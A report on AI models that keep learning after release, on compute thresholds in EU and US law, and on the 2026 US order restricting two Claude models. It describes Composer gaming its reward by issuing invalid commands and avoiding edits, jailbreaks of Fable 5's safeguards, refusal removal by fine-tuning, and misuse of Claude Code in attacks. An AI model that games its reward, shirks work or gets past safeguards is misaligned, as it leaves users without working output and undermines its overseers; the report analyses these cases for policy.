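A simplified version of the reward is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 if the model shows nothing. If p is the chance that the user accepts, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

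0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

This is positive only when p is above 25 per cent, so the model learns to stay silent when it is unlikely to be right. The training step estimates which change in the weights would raise the average reward:

direction of change = average of (reward × gradient of log(probability of the suggestion))

The gradient shows how to adjust each weight to make a given suggestion more likely. Calculating it requires suggestions from the version being trained, so users' reactions to the previous version are out of date after each step. This is why Cursor releases new versions so often.

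The new model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, but users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate, so the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Most of the gain came from leaving out suggestions that users would have rejected.

Cursor later applied the method to Composer, an agent that edits files and runs commands. According to *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a March 2026 post by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, each cycle collects billions of tokens from user sessions and takes about five hours. Cursor tests every new version and releases it only if it has not become significantly worse. In a trial comparing versions on real users, the rate at which Composer's edits stayed in the code rose by 2.28 per cent, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13 per cent.

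Composer also learned two unwanted habits. Cursor had been discarding examples in which Composer issued an invalid command, so Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it would probably fail, which avoided a negative reward. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that Composer was editing less and changed the reward.

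Other companies could copy the method. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes public software that sends users' accept and reject decisions to a training server, then sends the updated model back to the users. GitHub has instead improved its competing edit-suggestion model through separate releases.

### SEAL: a model that writes its own training data

Cursor's staff decide what their models train on and how. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, a system from MIT that leaves part of this decision to the model. When the model receives a new passage of text, it writes a *self-edit*, which in the main experiment is a list of statements that follow from the passage. Software then fine-tunes the model on those statements.

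At first the model is not very good at writing self-edits, so the researchers train this skill through reinforcement learning. In each round, the model writes five self-edits for each of 50 passages. The software fine-tunes a separate copy of the model on each self-edit, then tests the copy with questions about the passage without showing it the text. It does this three times per self-edit to reduce the effect of chance, for a total of 750 short training runs. For each passage, the researchers keep the self-edit that led to the best answers, and they train the original model to write more like those 50 examples.

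The short runs use *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, LoRA adds the product of two narrow tables, 4,096 by 32 and 32 by 4,096. Training adjusts about 262,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

Zweiger and colleagues tested SEAL on Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, after two rounds. They fine-tuned the model on 200 new passages, first one at a time and then all together, and asked it 974 questions about them.

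| Training material | One passage at a time | All 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passages alone | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passages and the untrained model's statements | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passages and GPT-4.1's statements | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| SEAL | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Training on the passages alone barely improved the model's answers, so nearly all the improvement came from how the model restated the material. SEAL's lead of 0.7 points over GPT-4.1 in the middle column could easily be chance, but its lead was larger when the model had to learn all the passages. Even with SEAL, the model got more than half the questions wrong. Zweiger and colleagues chose these passages because the model can understand them when they are in the prompt, so for a short text, putting it in the prompt is much more reliable than training on it.

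In a second experiment, a model with 1 billion parameters chose its own training settings for visual puzzles. It solved them in 72.5 per cent of attempts, compared with 20 per cent before it had learned to choose settings and none without fine-tuning. With settings designed by people, it solved them all. The test used only eight puzzles, which the researchers had picked from those the model could solve with the right settings.

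SEAL also shows a mild form of *catastrophic forgetting*, in which new training overwrites what a network learned before. When the researchers fine-tuned it on eight passages one after another, its answers about the earlier passages gradually became worse, though they did not collapse. Its independence is limited too, because its reinforcement learning needs questions and correct answers for every passage. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), which builds on SEAL, points out that a self-edit could in principle be any program that improves the model or the software around it. Both studies limit self-edits to training data and settings.

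### What is in use in late 2026

No known method works for every kind of learning. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared several methods on tasks that arrive in sequence. Those that rewrite the prompt adapted quickly to each new stage but did worse on later tasks. Reinforcement learning was best at keeping up with changed facts, but errors in the reward easily disrupted it.

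Google's Nested Learning gives a model some weights that change quickly and others that change slowly, to reduce forgetting. Transformer reports that HOPE, the design's test model, has at most 1.3 billion parameters. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that the method probably just makes the model "forget a little bit less". But the LessWrong essay *Are we in a continual learning overhang?* argues that models that learn by updating their weights may be closer than most people assume.

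Companies already sell narrower versions. Engram trains models on each customer's information, according to AI Engineer's *Enterprise AI memory and agent infrastructure*. Quartz (2026) reports that Engram launched in June with $98 million in funding and early partnerships with Microsoft, Notion and the legal AI company Harvey. In its vision statement, *The plural of intelligence*, Noeri promises customers specialised AIs that "keep learning from real work". The computer scientist Yejin Choi, who wrote the statement with Carlos Guestrin, had warned at Davos in January that earlier safety tests may no longer be valid for models that learn after deployment.

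Continual learning is also useful for small industrial models. Feuerriegel (2026), in *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, tested it on five years of Bosch data covering 25 product configurations. Continual learning reduced cost-related measures by more than 40 per cent compared with the alternatives, which included ordinary fine-tuning. The software company MVTec has added continual learning to its image-recognition software for factories (Automation World, *Deep Learning Software Upgrade*, 2026).

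Notes are common, and a few products retrain their weights often, but no leading general-purpose chatbot is known to update its weights continuously from conversations. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* attributes this partly to a lack of trust. Before companies let a model alter itself, they need to know they can detect poisoned data, protect privacy and undo a bad update. The newsletter predicts that weight updates after release will spread first in high-volume work with clear feedback, which describes Cursor's products well.

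### The compute of one update

Jackson and colleagues don't give Composer's size or training token count. A rough estimate can instead use GLM-5.2, which has 40 billion active parameters and was trained on 28.5 trillion tokens. If "billions of tokens" means between 1 and 10 billion, and each token goes through training once, the 6 × N × D formula gives 2.4 × 10^20 to 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP per update. As with the relearning ratio, the update's share of the original training compute depends only on the two token counts.

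SEAL took about six hours on two H100 chips to complete a round of 750 short runs, and 30 to 45 seconds to test one self-edit. The estimate below assumes the same useful rate per chip as before. Alibaba trained the Qwen2.5 models on up to 18 trillion tokens, so the 7-billion-parameter version took about 8 × 10^23 FLOP.

| Update | FLOP | Share of original training |
|---|---|---|
| Composer, 1 billion tokens | 2.4 × 10^20 | 0.0035% |
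| Composer, 10 billion tokens | 2.4 × 10^21 | 0.035% |
| SEAL, testing one self-edit | about 3 × 10^16 | about 0.000004% |
| SEAL, one round | 1.7 × 10^19 | 0.002% |

The Composer figures are probably too high, because much of an agent's input is repeated text. The SEAL figures include the compute used to write the self-edits and answer the questions. At $2 per chip-hour, a SEAL round costs about $24.

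### What frequent updates would change

**Tests go out of date.** The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes an imaginary coding assistant that passes its safety tests and then learns from its users. Security researchers discuss software flaws with it for legitimate reasons, and it gets better at exploiting such flaws. Other users object, usually with good reason, when it refuses a request, so it learns to refuse less.

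There is some evidence that this could happen. Composer's habit of avoiding edits shows that training on users' reactions can change a model's behaviour in ways its developer didn't intend. In the Deep Ignorance experiments, fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopaedia articles quickly undid one type of safeguard. GLM-5.3 also became better at writing exploits than Z.ai expected, though this happened before release, when outsiders could still test the model. If a provider trained a model already in use, a similar unexpected improvement might come after the tests were over.

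Comparing files may not reveal that a model has changed. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) proposes a way for a model to keep learning while its published 4-bit file stays the same. The paper argues that the main drawback of learning after release is that the model loses its certification, because test reports and outside approvals refer to one exact set of stored numbers. With this method, an inspector could confirm that the file was the approved one and still not know how the running model behaved.

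**Small updates add up.** Composer's cycle could run about 1,750 times a year. On the assumptions above, a year of updates would take between 6 and 61 per cent of the original training compute, though no single update would exceed 0.035 per cent. At the upper figure, the total would pass a third of the original compute after about six and a half months. In the EU, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's duties at that share. The updates would reach it only if regulators added them together, because each one is far too small to reach it alone.

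If each customer's copy of a model learns from that customer's work, the copies diverge, and testing one reveals less about the others. Cursor is exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, and Engram already trains on each customer's information. With LoRA, a provider can store one base model and a small addition for each customer, instead of a full model for each. But a provider with 1,000 customers would then have 1,000 versions to test.

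**Small machines can train models.** Qwen2.5-7B takes up about 15 GB at 16 bits per weight, so a gaming card with 32 GB has enough memory to fine-tune it with LoRA. An eight-chip server that trained all year would perform about 10^23 FLOP, or 1.5 per cent of the estimated compute for GLM-5.2's pre-training. That is about thirty times the share Anthropic needed to remove GLM-5.3's refusals. Owners of such machines could exchange their LoRA additions, though it is unclear whether many small additions could be combined into a skill that would otherwise require one large training run.

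There are good reasons to think that none of this matters much yet. The measured changes are limited. Composer's gains in user satisfaction were a few per cent, and SEAL learned facts from short passages but lost earlier ones. Cursor's larger improvements still come from separate training. Its *Composer 2.5* attributes the model's progress to more training, more complex practice tasks and new learning methods. Transformer notes that LoRA suits small changes but can't handle larger changes in skill. Liu adds that people still have to prepare the data, whereas a system that learned as people do would collect its own.

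The frequent updates that exist are also run centrally. Finishing one of Composer's training steps within an hour would take roughly 170 to 1,700 of the chips assumed earlier. Cursor can stop the process, test each version and return to an old one. A home user lacks the chips and the millions of people whose reactions supply the rewards. According to the Oxford article, despite its warning, continual learning at scale hasn't arrived for frontier models and may be far off by the standards of AI.

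The argument about depth is the weaker one. Post-training alone gave GLM-5.3 its hacking skill, so a deep change doesn't require a new base model. A provider with a large cluster could also do such training after release. Someone with a single server does face limits on data and compute, and at that scale occasional fine-tuning by skilled people is a more immediate concern than a model that improves by itself.

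### Rules for systems that change in use

The EU AI Act allows for systems that learn in use. Its strictest rules on this apply to *high-risk* systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Before sale, the provider must show through a conformity assessment that the system meets the Act's requirements. A new assessment is required after a *substantial modification*, which Article 3 defines as a change that the provider didn't plan for in the original assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose.

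Under Article 43, changes to a system that continues to learn don't count as a substantial modification if the provider decided on them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. Article 15 requires providers to limit feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs become part of its later training data. Article 72 requires them to keep monitoring the system after sale.

General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, fall under other provisions of the Act. Recital 111 counts the computing used to improve a model "prior to deployment", which fits Composer's cycle badly. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines partly fill this gap by treating a provider's later work on its own model, even after release, as part of the same model's life cycle, so the provider's duties continue.

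The United States has a more detailed system for medical devices. In 2022 Congress allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a *predetermined change control plan* together with a device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without asking for approval each time. FDA guidance from December 2024 says that a plan should contain:

- a description of the planned changes, including whether they happen automatically and whether they affect all devices or only some
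- a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing the update
- an assessment of the benefits and risks

The plan for a hypothetical program that detects bleeding in brain scans could allow retraining on images from new scanners, provided that the program still finds at least 95 per cent of bleeds in a fixed set of test scans. An update that failed this test could not go to hospitals. Teaching the program to detect tumours would be outside the plan and would need a new application.

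The Oxford article proposes something similar for AI models in general. A developer would have to keep a model within a measurable distance of the tested version, and a larger change would trigger new tests. The article also suggests keeping detailed logs of what the model learned and separating the parts that learn from the parts that hold safety behaviour, but says none of these ideas is fully developed.

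A general-purpose model is harder to cover than a brain-scan program because nobody can list everything it might learn, but developers could at least repeat tests for known dangers. Japan's test of GLM-5.3 on 41 browser flaws would have cost $679 at Z.ai's prices, so running it after every update, at one update every five hours, would cost about $1.2 million a year. A large provider could afford that, or it could test less often and limit how much the model changes between tests. These measures wouldn't work for a model that someone downloads and retrains on their own server.

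## The EU AI Act and other laws that count training compute

When a model's training compute exceeds a legal threshold, its developer takes on extra duties, such as testing the model for dangerous abilities and reporting serious incidents. The threshold is 10^25 FLOP in the European Union and 10^26 FLOP in California. At the useful rate and rental price assumed earlier, training runs of those sizes cost about $14 million and $139 million, respectively.

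### Why lawmakers count operations

Lawmakers want to pick out the models most likely to be dangerous, and models trained with more compute tend to be more capable. Compute also has practical advantages. California requires officials who review its definitions to consider three qualities, which the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page sets out:

- whether a developer can tell before training that the law will cover it
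- how simple the decision is
- whether outsiders can verify it

Compute does well on the first two. Developers plan their chips and budget months ahead, but they can't get test scores until they have a model to test. Compute does worse on the third because most developers keep their totals secret.

A high threshold also spares small companies. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, counted around 20 models above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2024 and none known to exceed 10^26.

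### The European presumption

The EU AI Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with *systemic risk*, meaning models with "high-impact capabilities". Article 51 presumes that a model has such capabilities if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The provider must then notify the European Commission within two weeks, though it can argue that its model is an exception. Article 55 requires the provider to evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk, and it can change the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey from September, lists the threshold as in force.

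Under Recital 111 of the Act, the training compute total includes all activities meant to improve the model before deployment, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines let a provider estimate the total from its hardware (chips × time × useful operations per second per chip) or from the size of the model and its training data (6 × parameters × training tokens).

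GLM-5.2's pre-training used an estimated 6.8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 68 per cent of the threshold. Z.ai has published no compute figure for post-training, so nobody outside the company can tell whether GLM-5.3 exceeds the threshold. Another 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP would bring the total to the threshold, and about 1,600 chips could have performed that much computation in the 59 days between the release of GLM-5.2 and the announcement of GLM-5.3.

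The answer matters because the Act exempts open-source models from some of its documentation duties only if they pose no systemic risk. Z.ai would need little more than a copyright policy and a summary of its training data if GLM-5.3 were below the threshold, but would have to assess and reduce risks such as the model's hacking skill if it were above. The Commission could resolve the question by designating GLM-5.3 as posing systemic risk, based on its test results.

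### When someone else modifies the model

Under the guidelines, a company that alters another developer's model becomes a provider itself if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for other general-purpose models. The Commission acknowledged that few modifications at the time would reach these thresholds.

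For GLM-5.3, a third of the estimated pre-training is 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which would cost about $3.1 million. Removing the model's refusals took roughly one seven-hundredth of that. Other modifications from the earlier cases also stay below the line:

| Modification | Share of original compute | Above one third? |
|---|---|---|
| Removing GLM-5.3's refusals | 0.05% | no |
| Teaching a Deep Ignorance model everything the strong filter removed | about 9% | no |
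| Training gpt-oss for misuse with $1 million of chips | 24% | no |
| The same with $1.4 million | 33% | at the limit |

Even the fallback figure for ordinary models, 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, is ten times what Anthropic used to remove the refusals.

The rule suits its purpose of sparing thousands of companies that make small adjustments to a model from duplicating the original developer's paperwork. But it measures the effort that goes into a modification, and the most dangerous modifications can take very little. Lowering the share would not help much against criminals, because they are unlikely to file documents with the Commission. The duties can make a difference earlier, when the original developer decides whether to publish the weights and could be required to test what others might do with them.

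### American laws

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10^23, about the amount used to train the smaller version of Evo 2. Pistillo and Villalobos found the order's wording unclear about whether fine-tuning counted. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

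California's legislature first passed a stricter bill, Senate Bill 1047. It would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train, as well as fine-tuned versions of them if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost over $10 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, and in his veto message he asked whether regulation should be based on cost and computation or on a system's actual risks.

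He signed a lighter law, SB 53, a year later. It keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations, and the total includes later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, according to the law firm Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Developers above the threshold must publish a transparency report before they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. According to the National Law Review, the most demanding duties apply only if the developer and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. These larger companies must publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks, but the state sets no standard for what the framework has to achieve. The California State Assembly's analysis of the bill describes catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in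 damage.

SB 53 has no equivalent of the one-third rule. It defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations on the model. A company that fine-tunes someone else's model is therefore covered only if it uses, or intends to use, that much compute itself.

New York's RAISE Act went further on distillation. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of compute. It also covered any model distilled from one of these using more than $5 million of compute, but had no comparable clause for fine-tuning. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law, including that law's $500 million revenue test.

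At the prices assumed here, even the $5 million clause would miss a lot of training. Training Muse Glimmer, Meta's model for gaming cards, would cost about $3.5 million by the 6 × N × D formula. If its teacher had 100 billion active parameters, running the teacher over the same 15 trillion tokens would cost another $4.2 million, so whether the model passed $5 million would depend on whether the teacher's computation counts. Fine-tuning an existing model of 33 billion parameters on a billion tokens of a stronger model's answers would cost under $300.

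Illinois has since enacted its own law, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three states' laws by the think tank AEI. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the think tank CSIS, notes that SB 53 and RAISE bind only developers, whereas SB 1047 would also have placed duties on companies that rent out computing power. None of the three laws discussed here in detail therefore applies to a person who downloads a finished model and runs it.

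California's legislature recognized in SB 53 that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require additional legislation (text reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). GLM-5.3 was a few months behind the frontier when it matched Claude Mythos Preview at writing exploits.

### Claude models below 10^26

According to Kaplan's December 2026 account, most of that year's Claude models fall below California's threshold, including some that advanced the frontier. Many used considerably less compute, according to the passage backslashN quotes. In the same discussion, Vladimir Nesov guesses that Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.8 were below the threshold and that Mythos, Fable and probably Opus 5.5 were above it.

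If so, Anthropic is still a frontier developer under SB 53, but the law doesn't require a transparency report for most of its 2026 models. Anthropic publishes such reports anyway. A less careful company with equally efficient methods could build models near the frontier without being covered by the law at all.

The programmer Simon Willison (2025) reported that Anthropic had told him Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. At $2 per chip-hour, $30 million buys about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the European threshold and well below the Californian one. Anthropic said at the time that future models would be much bigger.

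Kaplan attributes the low totals to better algorithms. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) summarises his figures on how much reinforcement learning can add. Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 were almost equally good at predicting text after pre-training, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was better than o3 at predicting text, yet scored 137 to o3's 149. The scores come from tests run with different settings, so small differences may not mean much. Kaplan wants limits on AI development to depend on what finished models can do, how well they can evade monitoring and how much of the work on their successors is done by AI.

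Anthropic has also recommended a lower threshold of 10^25 FLOP for models from large developers. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said on 4 December that the company had done so since June, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. In his view, relying on 10^26 alone had already left an incident involving Hugging Face outside regulation. He expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently. The lower threshold might also cover developers of open-weight models, such as Z.ai.

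David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected on 30 November that a threshold of 10^25 FLOPs is about 100 times below the leading models, which he put at roughly 10^27. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he fears that the costs would burden small developers and help rich laboratories. Kaplan's disclosure four days later weakens the first objection, because most of Anthropic's recent models used less than ten times the proposed threshold and may not have exceeded it. Whether the costs would burden small developers depends on how the law is written. A revenue test like California's would exempt them, but it would also exempt a small company that published a dangerous model.

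California may change its approach. The first recommendations on updating SB 53's definitions are due by 1 January 2027 (State of California, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*). In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) treat the choice of which companies to cover as one of the main decisions in implementing the law. In November, an expert report for the governor proposed baseline standards for all AI companies, independent testing throughout development and a power to order emergency shutdowns (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The shutdown power would work only for hosted models.

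### Four ways to stay under a threshold

Developers can also train a more capable model without a matching rise in the compute counted under these laws. Pistillo and Villalobos describe four techniques for doing this and suggest a correction for each.

A developer can train a model to just below the threshold and then fine-tune it with an amount of compute that is also below the threshold. This avoids the law only if the law doesn't add the two amounts together. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that fine-tuning produces a clear gain in general performance, of about 2 per cent, once it uses 14.4 per cent as much compute as the original training. They recommended that the United States count fine-tuning compute when it exceeds 15 per cent of the original. SB 53 and the EU Act now count all of a developer's own fine-tuning, which largely closes this loophole.

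**Model reuse** means using an existing model to help train a new one. Besides distillation, it includes *kickstarting*, in which the new model at first learns partly by imitating the old one, and *reincarnation*, in which a developer carries over what an earlier system learned. The suggested correction assumes that reuse cuts training compute by up to a factor of ten. Applying the full correction to Muse Glimmer would raise its figure from 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, a quarter of the European threshold, to 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, two and a half times the threshold.

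In **model expansion**, the developer trains a small model, adds more weights to it and continues training. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this saves 20 to 76 per cent of training compute. A model that took 6 × 10^24 FLOP this way would be equivalent to one trained from scratch with between 7.5 × 10^24 and 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. The European threshold lies inside that range, so whether the law applied would depend on which estimate of the saving was used to correct the count.

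A developer can train a smaller model and use more compute when running it, letting it reason for longer or make more attempts. Using 100 to 1,000 times the usual running compute typically replaces a 100-fold increase in training compute. In mathematics and programming, using 100,000 to 1,000,000 times the usual running compute can replace a 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold increase in training compute.

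Pistillo and Villalobos point out that these figures come from experiments other researchers designed for different purposes. The corrections would also make the threshold more complicated. An inspector would need to know which older models a developer had used and how, and a company has reason to hide that it distilled a competitor's hosted model.

### Hooker's criticism and the case for a first filter

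The computer scientist Sara Hooker argues that compute thresholds are shortsighted because the relationship between training compute and risk is unstable. She says better data, better algorithms and techniques applied after training keep changing what a given amount of compute can achieve, so a fixed threshold goes out of date, and a small model may be riskier than a large one. If governments do use thresholds, she would prefer ones that are updated as the field changes and combined with other measures of risk.

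The cases in earlier sections support much of this. Z.ai used post-training alone to more than double its model's score on exploit writing. At the rate of progress that Ho and colleagues estimate, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 10^25 in about 15 months. At the slowest published rate, that drop would take about five years. To keep covering the same capability, a government would have to lower its threshold repeatedly, and each reduction would bring more companies under the law.

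Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defend compute thresholds as a first filter. They argue that compute should be used only to choose which models to examine more closely, and that tests of those models should then determine which precautions are needed. An unnecessary test is relatively cheap for a developer that can afford a large training run, so the filter can be imprecise as long as it misses few dangerous models. This answers the complaint that compute doesn't measure risk directly, but it makes the level of the threshold more important. When frontier models fall below 10^26, a filter at that level misses the models it was meant to select.

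A compute threshold that misses later imitations can still give defenders the "critical period" that Heim and Pilz describe, as long as it covers the leading developers. The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP is still reasonable for that purpose in late 2026, especially because the Commission can also cover individual models that fall below it.

### Counting the compute used to run a model

Pistillo and Villalobos want regulators to take running compute into account as well. One way to do so is to add the logarithms of both kinds of compute and give running compute a weight:

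score = log10(training compute) + w × log10(running compute ÷ usual running compute)

Ord's rule of thumb for effective training has this form, with w = 0.7. Logarithms fit the evidence because each tenfold increase in compute tends to improve performance by a similar amount. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) derives the same pattern from a mathematical model that treats reasoning as a search through connected skills.

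The difficulty is deciding how much running compute to enter. GLM-5.2's pre-training gives a score of 24.8. With Ord's weight, the score reaches 25, the equivalent of the European threshold, when a user runs the model with 1.7 times the usual compute, and 26 at about 47 times. The same model file would therefore be above or below the legal threshold depending on a setting that each user can change.

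Lawmakers could avoid this by fixing a standard budget for every model, but they would still need the right weight. The exchange rates of Pistillo and Villalobos imply weights from 0.5 to 1. Across that range, GLM-5.2 would need 15 to 216 times the usual running compute to reach a score of 26. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues also find that the best way to use extra compute depends on the task's difficulty and the model's skill, so a single weight is unlikely to suit hacking, biology and mathematics equally well. It would be simpler to test what each model can do with a large budget, as the UK AI Security Institute did in its hacking study.

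Counting all the compute used to run a model would be worse, because the total mostly measures how popular the model is. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues cite figures showing that running models took 60 per cent of the energy Google used for machine learning between 2019 and 2021. A widely used translation program would exceed the limit, while someone who ran GLM-5.3 long enough to write one exploit would add almost nothing to that model's total.

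Ansari surveys twenty mechanisms governments could use while models are running. These monitor how people use a model, verify facts such as which model a provider is really running, or enforce limits. Ansari rates each from "currently deployable" to "speculative". Related proposals would have cloud companies check their customers' identities, as banks do, though that is harder for millions of small automated requests than for a few customers who rent whole clusters.

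Fifteen of the twenty mechanisms rely on technology that at least one major provider already uses in its products. The rating covers only whether the technology exists, not whether the mechanism is ready to be used as regulation. A second rater checked seven mechanisms and gave the same rating on five. The other two ratings differed by one step.

The results are much weaker against people who try to get around the mechanisms. Ansari finds that the mechanisms are ready only if the organisation running the model cooperates and the user is at most moderately skilled. No mechanism was adequate against a well-resourced state that runs the model itself. Fine-tuning removes the controls inside the model, and only controls on the provider's platform can survive it.

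Someone who runs GLM-5.3 on their own server is both the host and the user, so no other company can monitor or refuse their requests. Ansari bases the ratings on major commercial providers and treats privately run models as a gap in coverage. A criminal who rents a server may leave traces with the cloud company, but the company would have to recognise one eight-chip customer among thousands. Rules on running models can therefore add a lot of control over hosted models but very little over downloaded ones.

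## The June 2026 US order restricting Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreign person use its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Until then, US export controls on AI had dealt almost entirely with chips. This order applied to two specific models, regardless of how much compute was used to train them, so it tested whether a government can control who uses a model after training.

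Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected defenders in Project Glasswing.

### From shutdown to restoration

Most of the dates come from two Anthropic documents, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) and *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

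| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 12 June, 5:21 pm Eastern Time | Anthropic receives the order and then switches off both models for everyone |
| 16 June | Z.ai publishes the weights of GLM-5.2 |
| 23 June | A customer files a lawsuit against the order |
| 26 June | Commerce drops the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for listed organisations and Anthropic's foreign staff |
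| 30 June | Commerce lifts the remaining controls |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 worldwide |

The letter required an "individually-validated license" for any transfer of the models to a foreign person anywhere, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). US citizens and permanent residents could have kept their access, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

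The release date for GLM-5.2 comes from CAISI (2026). Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?*, say the model was released a day after the order and describe the release as a response to it. Z.ai may have timed or advertised the release with the order in mind, but it must have trained the model before the order.

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. The researchers had found prompts that got past Fable 5's safeguards and led it to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. David Sacks, the former White House adviser, said the technique enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the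 problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic called the technique narrow and the flaws minor.

Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and every model it tested could write the same demonstration, including the older Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, though Amazon and the government had the report and could check it. The company has since begun drafting a scale for rating such bypasses with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. One of the scale's four proposed criteria is how far a bypass takes a user beyond tools already available. By Anthropic's results, Amazon's technique would score very low on this criterion.

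### What a provider can do with a hosted model

Within hours, Anthropic withdrew Fable 5, which it says was deployed to hundreds of millions of people. A provider can also restrict access more selectively. The 26 June letter restored access to Mythos 5 for a list of organisations, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

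The provider can improve the safeguards without changing the model. Anthropic uses *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that look dangerous. It sets them to block some probably harmless requests too, so that a trick that gets slightly past them usually yields nothing dangerous. During the shutdown, Anthropic trained a new classifier that stops Amazon's technique in over 99 per cent of cases but interrupts ordinary programming work more often. Fable 5's blocked requests go to the weaker Opus 4.8.

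Hosting also leaves records. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate misuse. Records don't prevent every attack. Michael Aaron Cody's *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) describes an earlier one, which Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. A group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state had posed as a security firm doing authorised tests and used Claude Code to attack about 30 companies and government bodies. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. It could hardly have made that estimate if the attackers had run the model on their own machines.

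These controls work only while every copy of the weights is on the provider's servers. Someone who steals or downloads the weights can run the model without the classifiers or the stored records, and no order to the provider can switch that copy off. CAISI tested how well GLM-5.2 resists manipulative prompts, but noted that people who host the model themselves can get around its safeguards. Fable 5 may be larger than GLM-5.2, so a thief might need several servers to run it.

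### Whether using a hosted model is an export

The Commerce Department imposed the requirement through an "is informed" letter, which can bind one company immediately and without public consultation. The requirement is legally difficult to apply to a hosted model because users never receive the weights.

US rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* gives reasons to doubt that using Fable 5 involves a release. Under a 2016 rule, potential access to technology doesn't count as a release, and the Commerce Department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these controls.

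Commerce could answer that users might copy the model's abilities through distillation. The essay counters this with a comparison to ordinary software. The rules on releases to foreigners inside the country cover source code, the instructions that programmers write, but not object code, the version a computer runs, even though a skilled person can laboriously reconstruct source code from object code.

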